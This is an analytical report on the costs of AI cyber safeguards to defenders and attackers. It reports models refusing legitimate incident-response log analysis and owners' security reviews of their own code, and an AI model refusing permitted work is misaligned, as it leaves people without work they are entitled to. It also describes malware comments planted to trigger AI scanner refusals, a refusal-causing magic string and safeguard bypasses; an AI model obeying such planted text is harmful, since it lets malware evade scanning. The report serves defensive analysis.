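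The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The attacker had cut stolen data into pieces, scrambled them with a key and compressed them, so a plain search of the logs missed most of the exposed secrets. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the team used GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding and recover the key, which had leaked into the logs, and then found about four times as many secrets as before. GLM-5.2 was clearly useful, but nobody has reported how well Opus or Fable would have done the same work without safeguards, so the loss of capability from switching is unknown.

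Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials away from outside companies. Many security teams would want that even if hosted models never refused, so refusals don't account for the whole cost of running their own model.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model of their own ready before an incident, but added that "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. He says in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads or get their accounts flagged during an incident. Forlini points out that Delangue's business depends on open-source AI and that he has opposed restrictions on it. Forlini also quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's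 AI and crypto czar, who used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

When Hugging Face published its first disclosure, it did not know who the attacker was. It wrote that no usage policy had bound the attacker, whether the agent ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models in an internal test, and ZenML reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safety classifiers to measure what the models could do. The attacker did face fewer restrictions than the defenders, but because a developer had removed its own safeguards. The case is therefore little evidence of how easily a criminal could avoid refusals by changing models.

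### How much time the refusals cost

Published accounts of the delay seem to conflict. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but gives no figure. Hugging Face reports that AI analysis let it finish in hours what usually takes days. *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, the SANS Institute's summary of a panel discussion, says that rebuilding the timelines took about a day, compared with three or four days in the past.

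Both can be right, because Hugging Face and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, compare AI analysis with older methods, while Talos compares the actual response with one in which the first models had cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analysis would have taken four days by hand and took one day with GLM-5.2, after the team had lost half a day to refusals and switching models. The team would have finished two and a half days earlier than by hand, but half a day later than with a hosted model that worked equally fast and didn't refuse. Nobody has published the actual time lost.

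The attacker's last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, and the disclosure of 16 July already described the analysis. If the team began analysing the full log after cutting access, the refusals, the switch and the first analysis all happened within about three days. The refusals would then have given the attacker no extra time inside the network, although they could have delayed the discovery of stolen credentials that still worked. If the analysis began while the attacker was active, the same delay could have been more harmful.

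According to ZenML, Hugging Face's monitoring connected the warning signs but did not rate them as serious enough to call in the staff on duty, which also delayed the response. The attacker was still at work during this delay, so it may well have done more damage than the refusals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

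Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared for a refusal. Cisco Talos notes that the company's business is hosting open-weight models and that it had the expertise to switch models at short notice, which most organisations lack. A hospital or city council might have had to return to manual analysis. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, but few seem to have published such measurements. Recording when each refused task was eventually completed would provide the missing data on how long refusals delay work.

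### Why these logs caused refusals

Models refused none of the competition prompts classed as log analysis, but most of those were probably harmless questions about logs. Hugging Face had to submit data from a real intrusion, including attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the channels the attacker used to control hacked machines.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the incident, explains in a SANS Institute article that the agent had left its own monologues and pieces of test code among the evidence. The responders could not tell the test code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. A classifier that flagged the same code as alarming would have labeled it correctly, and its only error would have been about the task.

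The risk of a block also grows with the amount of material. If each log entry had an independent 1% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 63% of batches of 100 entries would be blocked. A student who pastes in three suspicious lines faces a much smaller risk.

The safeguards may differ too, since Hugging Face used 2026 services on which separate classifiers can stop a request. In its disclosure, the company blames the providers' "guardrails", which could mean trained refusals, classifiers or both.

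### Refused security reviews

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng describes how his team asked two coding agents to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source office agent he had helped release. Claude Code, running Fable 5, flagged the request and apparently tried to continue with a less capable model. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks on the software but then refused to go further. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

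The files in this case were ordinary source code, with no malware or intruder's commands, so the request itself probably triggered the block. Anthropic might have counted this block as correct under its rules at the time, even though Ng's team owned the project. The company relaxed those rules in September, so a team making the same request now would probably have less trouble with Claude.

Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help a team find flaws in its own code. Any benefit would have to come from refusing other people. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could submit it with the same request, and the provider would have no easy way to tell the attacker from the team. But the attacker could also download the open-weight models that Ng's team used, so the refusal protects OpenWorker only if Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have found important flaws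 that those models miss. We can't tell from Ng's account whether they would have, because he does not list what the review found. He also doesn't say how long the switch to open-weight models took.

Security specialists report similar experiences. Lee told the SANS Institute panel that models well below the most advanced had refused in the same way in his own tests. Ng has heard complaints from several security officers. DeGrazia writes in *When Frontier Models Say No* that providers design their restrictions for average users, not for analysts who process large amounts of attack data.

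Several of these sources have an interest in the conclusion. Ng promotes OpenWorker and campaigns for open-weight models, and DeGrazia teaches a course on running such models locally. But neither wants to abolish hosted models or their safeguards. DeGrazia recommends using both hosted and local models, and Ng accepts in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an earlier letter about the Hugging Face case, that models should refuse to help with clearly criminal acts.

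The way such stories reach the public matters more than these interests. An analyst whose agent reads a malware sample without trouble has no reason to write about it, so the same handful of reports could appear whether safeguards blocked one investigation in ten or one in ten thousand. One well-documented case can prove that safeguards sometimes stop real investigations, and it can reveal the cause, but estimating how often this happens requires counting the investigations that went smoothly.

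### Malware that tries to be refused

Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. Programmers build software with packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and many teams now ask a language model to check a suspicious package before installing it. In June 2026, the security companies Socket and JFrog described malicious packages containing text meant to make the model refuse to check them.

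The packages belonged to a wave of attacks related to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through such registries. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample that JFrog examined. Its malicious code, which the attacker had scrambled to hide its purpose, starts when someone installs the package. A long passage in plain English that resembled forbidden material about weapons preceded the code. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the passage does not interfere with the malware because it sits inside a comment, which JavaScript skips when it runs the file. A language model reads the comment along with the rest of the file.

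Text planted in malware more often tries to persuade a scanner that the file is safe, which works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions and gives a false answer. The passage in this sample can work by making the model refuse to answer, if the company's software treats a missing answer as a clean result. Training a model to ignore instructions in files would not necessarily help, since the subject of the text alone may trigger the safeguard. A stricter safeguard could make the trick more reliable.

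Attackers have an extra reason to put the text meant to trigger a refusal first, because a scanner that reads a file in sections may stop before it reaches any code. The position makes little difference if the scanner submits the whole file at once, since the safeguard then judges all of the input together.

JFrog gave the file to several models through chat apps, programming interfaces, the coding agent Claude Code and a program for running models locally. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every setting. In its chat app, Google's Gemini identified the malware, but its safeguards blocked the response over the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. A company could therefore test a scanner successfully in a chat app, then deploy the same model through an interface where safeguards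 block its response.

Cohen also watched blocked answers as they appeared. The models had begun to point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the safeguard replaced the answer with a refusal. This suggests that a separate classifier stopped the analysis, rather than the model itself.

The planted passage was about weapons, so the classifier that reacted may not have been the one for cybersecurity. If it wasn't, giving malware analysts a model with looser cyber restrictions would not fix the problem unless the provider also relaxed its other filters. Relaxing those would be harder to justify, because few malware analysts need help with questions about weapons.

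It is unclear how many attackers have put text in malware to make an AI refuse to analyse it. SecurityWeek counts 471 malicious artefacts across the affected npm and PyPI packages, and Boychenko, in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, reports 23 that Socket newly identified on PyPI. Both numbers measure the size of the attacks, not how many files contain such text. Schneier on Security refers only to "at least one malware developer".

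### Separating the planted text from the malware

JFrog used the same file throughout, so its comparison between models is fairly direct. The comparison doesn't show how the models that blocked the file would have treated the malware without the planted passage. The scrambled malicious code alone might have set off a cyber classifier.

Testing a harmless package and a malicious one, each with and without the passage, would separate the two causes. The same model would receive each of the four files many times, with the same request to check it for malware. If the planted text causes the refusals, the harmless package should be much more likely to trigger one when it contains the passage. If the malware causes them, the malicious package should often trigger one even without the passage. The two together could also cause more refusals than either would alone.

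Controlled studies of other material make it plausible that the malware's text causes refusals. In the closest of these, by Kucherenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 refused nearly a fifth of harmless requests about English versions of criminal judgments. The refusal rate for the malware could be considerably higher, because its author chose words that would trigger a safeguard, while nobody had planted anything in the judgments.

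A test of this kind should also record what happens after the refusal. A chat user may lose one answer, but the effect on an automated scanner depends on what the surrounding software does next.

### A test string that caused refusals

An earlier method needed no alarming content. Anthropic had published a fixed string of characters that made Claude return a refusal, so that developers could check how their programs handled one. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an attacker could make Claude stop by putting the same string in a log, a support ticket, a web page or any other text that a program passed to Claude. Frichette also links to a report of malware that used the string.

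After the first refusal, one copy of the string in the conversation history could stop every later step until someone removed it. A single line in an attacker's log could have ended the session of an agent investigating an intrusion. Someone could also use the string to avoid scrutiny, for example by making an AI system that checks customers' messages refuse to read theirs.

Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026, so the string no longer works. Planted text about forbidden subjects is harder to deal with. A company could filter out the string with a simple search because it was always the same, but an attacker can write about weapons in many different ways. The provider also can't turn off the classifier's reaction to such text, because it wants the classifier to notice when a user asks for help with a weapon.

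### What a scanner should do after a refusal

A refusal becomes dangerous when software treats it as a completed scan. Suppose a program uses a model to check packages for malware, and approves a package unless the reply contains the word "malicious". A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the program approves the package. A program that looks only for error codes could make the same mistake with Anthropic's interface, which doesn't return an error when a classifier refuses a request.

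Cohen recommends placing the file in a marked block and telling the model that everything inside is material to examine. This should help if the model has mistaken the file for a request. It may do little against a classifier that judges the whole input, because the forbidden text is still there. The scanner could remove comments first, since they do not affect how the program runs, but an attacker could move the forbidden text into a string that the program never uses. Analysts should also keep the original file, because the planted text is evidence.

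A more dependable fix is to record a refusal as "not scanned". In a hypothetical case, a scanner checks 10,000 packages and refuses 20, of which 5 contain malware. If the software treats refusals as clean results, all 5 get through. If it treats them as proof of malware, it wrongly rejects 15 harmless packages, and someone could get another person's package rejected by adding text that triggers a refusal. If it records all 20 as not scanned, a person, or a test run on an isolated machine, has to examine 0.2% of the packages. That is little extra work, but it would increase quickly if attackers flooded the registry with text that causes refusals.

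Conventional detection tools can examine these packages without reading the planted text as language. According to the analysis quoted by Schneier on Security, rules matching known malicious patterns, measures of how scrambled a file is and checks on a program's behaviour all still work. JFrog's sample had several obvious warning signs. It ran code during installation, although it was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data to programmers' tools and have no reason to run anything. It also unpacked and executed a large scrambled block.

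The planted passage can itself be a warning sign, since an ordinary package has little reason to contain text written to manipulate an AI scanner. Security tutorials and test files might contain such text legitimately, so it should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic verdict. Frichette also recommends an alert when refusals suddenly increase. This alert could reveal an attack that no single refusal would, provided the company knows how many refusals its scanner normally produces in a day.

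## What refusals cost attackers

Attackers can benefit from refusals, as the malware written to trigger them shows, but refusals also hinder attackers. Whether safeguards burden defenders more than attackers depends partly on how much attackers lose when a hosted model refuses their requests.

### The argument that attackers pay almost nothing

An attacker can respond to a refusal by downloading an open-weight model and running it outside any provider's filters. Cisco Talos argues that attackers don't need to get past a hosted model's safeguards, because they can pick a model with far fewer restrictions, while defenders have to go back to doing the work by hand after every refusal.

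An attacker who switches to an open-weight model spends time on setup once and then avoids every later refusal by the hosted model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setup takes 16 hours and the attacker then uses the model for 200 tasks that the hosted model would have refused. Setup then averages about five minutes per task. A defender who stays with the hosted model loses time at each refusal.

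Government tests suggest that leading open-weight models do little to stop an attack. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

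GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used, is similarly permissive. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Switching to an open-weight model can save attackers money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

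For some attacks, an open-weight model is already good enough. According to a report summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to exploit the delay before a fix reaches users loses little if a better model refuses to help.

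The weak point in the argument is that defenders can switch too. Talos explains that running a model in-house can mean months of waiting for chips, a large upfront investment and specialist staff that most security teams lack. But an attacker also needs chips and skills to privately run a large model such as Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Both sides can avoid the hardware problem by renting a model from a company that hosts it without extra filters, an option Talos also describes.

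Attackers and defenders probably differ more in their obligations than in their equipment. A hospital's security team may need to get a new supplier approved, check whether patient data would leave the building, and determine whether its rules allow a Chinese model. A criminal can skip these steps. The argument that refusals burden defenders more than attackers is therefore strongest for large, regulated defenders and weakest for a small security firm that already runs its own models.

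### How far behind open-weight models are

The main reply is that attackers who switch to an open-weight model get a weaker one. If the best hosted models are far better at hacking, an attacker who can't use them for it loses a valuable capability, even if the replacement never refuses.

In July, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind hosted ones by finding the earlier hosted model that performed about as well as each open-weight model. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and exploiting web applications, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The gap for models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the four-month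 figure.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cyber capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Its score matched the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier, and it did not clearly narrow the gap between open-weight and hosted models. For general capability, Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged only four months since January 2026.

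The most recent comparison is also of general capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the first hosted model to reach its score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an attacker is least disadvantaged just after a release.

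When hosted models improve quickly, a model a few months behind them can lack a whole level of ability. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The July tests of Kimi K3 show this gap in ability.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated network | 17 | 28.5 |
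| Complete attacks on that network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It is easier than a real one in some ways, because nobody defends the network, triggering alerts carries no penalty, and the designers built in a path to the goal. Kimi K3's one success still shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help once given initial access.

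AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off. The table therefore compares what an attacker can do with a downloaded model to what the same attacker could do with a hosted model that did not block cyberattacks. If attackers cannot bypass the safeguards, the difference between the columns roughly measures how much capability the safeguards kept from them that month.

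Open-weight models had narrowed this gap by the autumn. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, an ability they first saw in Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 also completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in a test by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading hosted models did better. Irregular's earlier *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported no verified successes for Kimi K3 on the firm's harder set of challenges.

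### Who needs the best model

A large gap between hosted models and GLM-5.3 does not by itself show that refusals hinder attackers more than defenders. When a hosted model wrongly refuses a defender, she loses the same capability as a refused attacker, and if they both switch to GLM-5.3, they fall equally far behind. As hosted models improve, a refusal sets both of them back further.

Attackers and defenders may need different abilities, however. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits. A defender who wants to find and repair flaws might lose little by switching to GLM-5.3, while an attacker who needs a working exploit would lose more. However, if the hosted models ran with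 their safeguards on, the CyberGym comparison overstates GLM-5.3's relative ability.

This difference favours the safeguards, but it does not cover all defensive work. Penetration testers need exploits as much as attackers do. Incident responders need a model that can read a huge log accurately, which neither benchmark measures.

Attackers also differ in how capable a model they need. Someone who breaks into poorly maintained networks with known exploits may get everything they want from a model that is seven months old. A group that looks for unknown flaws in a well-defended browser has much more to gain from the best model, so a refusal sets it back more. Safeguards on hosted models probably hinder ambitious attackers most, unless those attackers are skilled enough to do the work themselves.

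For everyone else, refusals mainly cause delay. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders outside such programmes benefit when a supplier fixes one of those flaws, but they still have to search their own code with a more restricted model.

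### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer can also make switching less attractive by releasing a model that is worse at hacking. Refusals alone would achieve little because, as AISI notes, anyone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

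The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of tasks, so the released version, which solved 81%, kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Even without the removed material, the new model is much more useful to an attacker than the old one.

The effect on attackers is smaller still because they can choose another model. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had removed nothing, an attacker who wants the highest score would have had 90.5%. Switching to DeepSeek's model limits the loss to about five points instead of nearly ten. The loss would have been larger if DeepSeek had made a similar cut.

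Unlike a refusal, this measure applies to every user, whatever they ask. A defender who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro to test her own company's software gets the weaker model too, and Moonshot can't restore the missing ability by checking her identity. She may still prefer it to a stronger hosted model that refuses the task.

### What attackers do after a refusal or a ban

Providers can ban accounts as well as refuse requests. Talos writes that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, those groups moved their research to models they ran on their own machines. This would be direct evidence for the argument, but Talos names no group and describes no case.

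The threat reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish can show only part of what refusals cost attackers. A provider can record what an account did before a ban, and may recognise the same person under a new name, but it cannot see what that person later does with a downloaded model. An attacker who gives up looks the same to the provider as one who successfully switches to such a model, because both stop sending requests. Evidence of switching would have to come from elsewhere, such as seized servers or leaked messages between criminals.

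Some evidence suggests that attackers are interested in open-weight models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security describes discussions in Russian-language forums about how easily GLM-5.2 can be made to help with hacking. These discussions show that hackers knew about the model within days of its release, but not that they came to it after a refusal or that it helped them break into anything.

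The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show how much refusals hinder attackers either, because OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers for the test. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, points out that the attacking models also ran with reduced cyber refusals. A criminal using OpenAI's public service would have faced both the classifiers and the usual refusals.

Some attackers will stay with a hosted model and try to get past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. When Fable 5 returned, nobody had found a universal bypass of it. A narrow bypass may be of limited use, because a break-in usually takes several different steps and the attacker needs help with every step they can't do alone. Finding a bypass also takes effort, and the attacker may have to find another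 after the provider updates its classifiers.

How much refusals hinder attackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed models. If a downloaded model can do the job, an attacker doesn't need to bypass a closed model's refusals. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose between using a weaker model and spending substantial resources trying to use the stronger one.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

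Nobody outside Anthropic had ordinary access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, so the period may look like a good test of the argument. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly and reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

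About 100 security professionals published an open letter against the order on 15 June. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The signatories included former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, and Joe Levy, head of the security company Sophos.

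Anthropic's tests support the part of the letter about risk. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its models back on sale, but others could check the result by giving the same code to the same models.

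The finding also weakens the claim that defenders lost much, at least for this kind of work. If weaker models could find these vulnerabilities for an attacker, they could also find them for the software's owner. The suspension mattered only where Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do things that other available models could not.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives two examples of what was at stake. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The two figures are not a controlled comparison, because the team may have searched more code or spent more time on the second project. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that Mythos could combine several minor bugs and write code to test whether the result was exploitable.

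Both companies were using a model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations. Their experience is better evidence of the effect of losing Mythos 5 than of losing Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked much of this work for the general public. The order did not cover the fallback model, Opus 4.8, so the suspension changed little for requests that Fable 5 would have blocked. Defenders lost more on tasks that Fable 5 would have handled itself, such as reading logs and repairing code.

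The suspension took the whole model away from people who had never sent it a suspicious request, while a refusal withholds only one answer. However, everyone knew about the suspension and could plan around it, whereas a refusal can come in the middle of an investigation. The letter is good evidence that many specialists valued access to the best models, but weak evidence about refusals, and its signatories did not measure what attackers lost.

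Withdrawing one hosted model may do little to limit attackers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, so attackers could then download a model with roughly the cyber capability of Opus 4.6 whether or not Fable 5 was available. Defenders could download it too, but Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, argues that banks and other critical infrastructure should scan their systems with the best AI. An open-weight model several months behind would not be an adequate replacement for them.

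### What someone gains beyond existing tools

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for rating bypasses of a model's cyber safeguards. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

Assessors score a bypass on four axes:

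| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique |

Assessors score capability gain first. If a bypass gives an attacker nothing new, they stop there and set its level at 0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example because the bypass has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

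Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a bypass that let a model discover it would have been serious. The same bypass would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this standard, the bypass that led to the suspension should score at or near 0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic responded with the new classifier, which also flagged more harmless requests. This burdened defenders and programmers but took little capability away from attackers. The extra caution could still have been worthwhile if the same technique might later have enabled something more dangerous, but the published findings don't show that it would have.

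The same comparison works for a defender's loss. If a model refuses to check a server for Log4Shell, the administrator can run a free scanner and loses a few minutes. If it refuses to search for a flaw that no other available tool can find, she may lose the chance to fix it before someone exploits it. Counting each as one refusal would hide nearly all of the difference. Breadth matters to her too, because she loses far less to a classifier that reacts to one unusual file than to one that reacts to all exploit code.

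A defender's alternatives may differ from an attacker's. If a hosted model refuses to decode a piece of malware that GLM-5.3 could decode equally well, a criminal who already runs GLM-5.3 loses nothing, while a hospital that has approved only that hosted model loses the only AI tool its staff are allowed to use that night. Hugging Face lost much less than such a hospital would, because it could run GLM-5.2 itself. The same refusal can therefore deserve a score near 0 for one person and a high score for another, and the gap between the best hosted and open-weight models determines only part of that score.

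## Verified access and other remedies

A provider can treat the hospital and the criminal differently only if it knows which of them is asking. Users could say who they are in the prompt, but a criminal could just as easily make the same claim. In the student competition, models also refused prompts with such statements more often than prompts without them.

An identity check outside the conversation is harder to fake than a claim made within it, because the applicant has to produce a passport or a business registration. The provider then loosens the safeguards for that account, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the user is telling the truth. The provider can also monitor the account and withdraw access. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the IT services company WWT, calls such programmes early moves towards "differential access", the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's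 idea of giving vetted defenders better models than everyone else.

Verified access is aimed at tasks that an AI misjudges because it doesn't know who is asking. It shows who a user is better than it shows whether she has permission for a particular job. A certified tester can still attack a company that never hired her, and the provider mostly has to take her word about each job.

### Anthropic's three tiers

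Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes. Project Glasswing gave its Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, about 50 at first and 150 more from June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then combined the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

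| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each one with the US government |

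Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

The Defense tier covers work that Anthropic classifies as benign and open to everyone, but the company admits in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Approval therefore mainly helps incident responders avoid false positives, while the Red Team tier gives penetration testers access to work that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

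van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes what leads people to apply. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of his coding session and the older Opus 4.8 took over, although he had no attack in mind. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Citing Anthropic's help pages, he explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. He applied the same day with a photo ID, a description of his work and links to his blog and public profiles. He still thinks the restriction is right.

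Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. The programme also changes only the cyber safeguards, so malware with planted text about weapons could still stop a verified analyst's scan.

An unattended agent can use this access. Until 15 December 2026, the Defense tier accepts API keys (the passwords that programs use) only if they expire within seven days. After that it will accept no API keys, which the higher tiers already reject. Anthropic recommends a system that gives the program short-lived credentials instead. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in the Red Team tier loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts as a user, so appointing one more could interrupt an agent's work.

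### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier, open to individuals and organisations, covers malware analysis, incident response and similar work. Its Red tier, open only to organisations, covers advanced security testing.

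OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the only published figures on how much each tier unblocks. OpenAI sent its models advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins, and counted how many they completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
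| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI describes Blue as removing the safeguards around the model, but the model's trained refusals remain, and they block almost all of these requests on their own. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. The test has little bearing on incident responders, who seldom need a chain of exploits, and OpenAI has not published the same comparison for log analysis or malware.

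GPT-5.6-Cyber is more permissive than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the worse result to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol refuses Blue users less, but its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for them. A verified responder therefore has to choose between the newest models and one that is more likely to accept the task.

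According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users can run GPT-5.5 in automated pipelines. But the looser safeguards are off by default. On newer models, a program's requests must include a setting that turns them on, and without it an approved company can still get ordinary refusals.

### Who is left out

Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied, how many it has approved, or how often approved users are still blocked. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the burden on defenders verification has removed.

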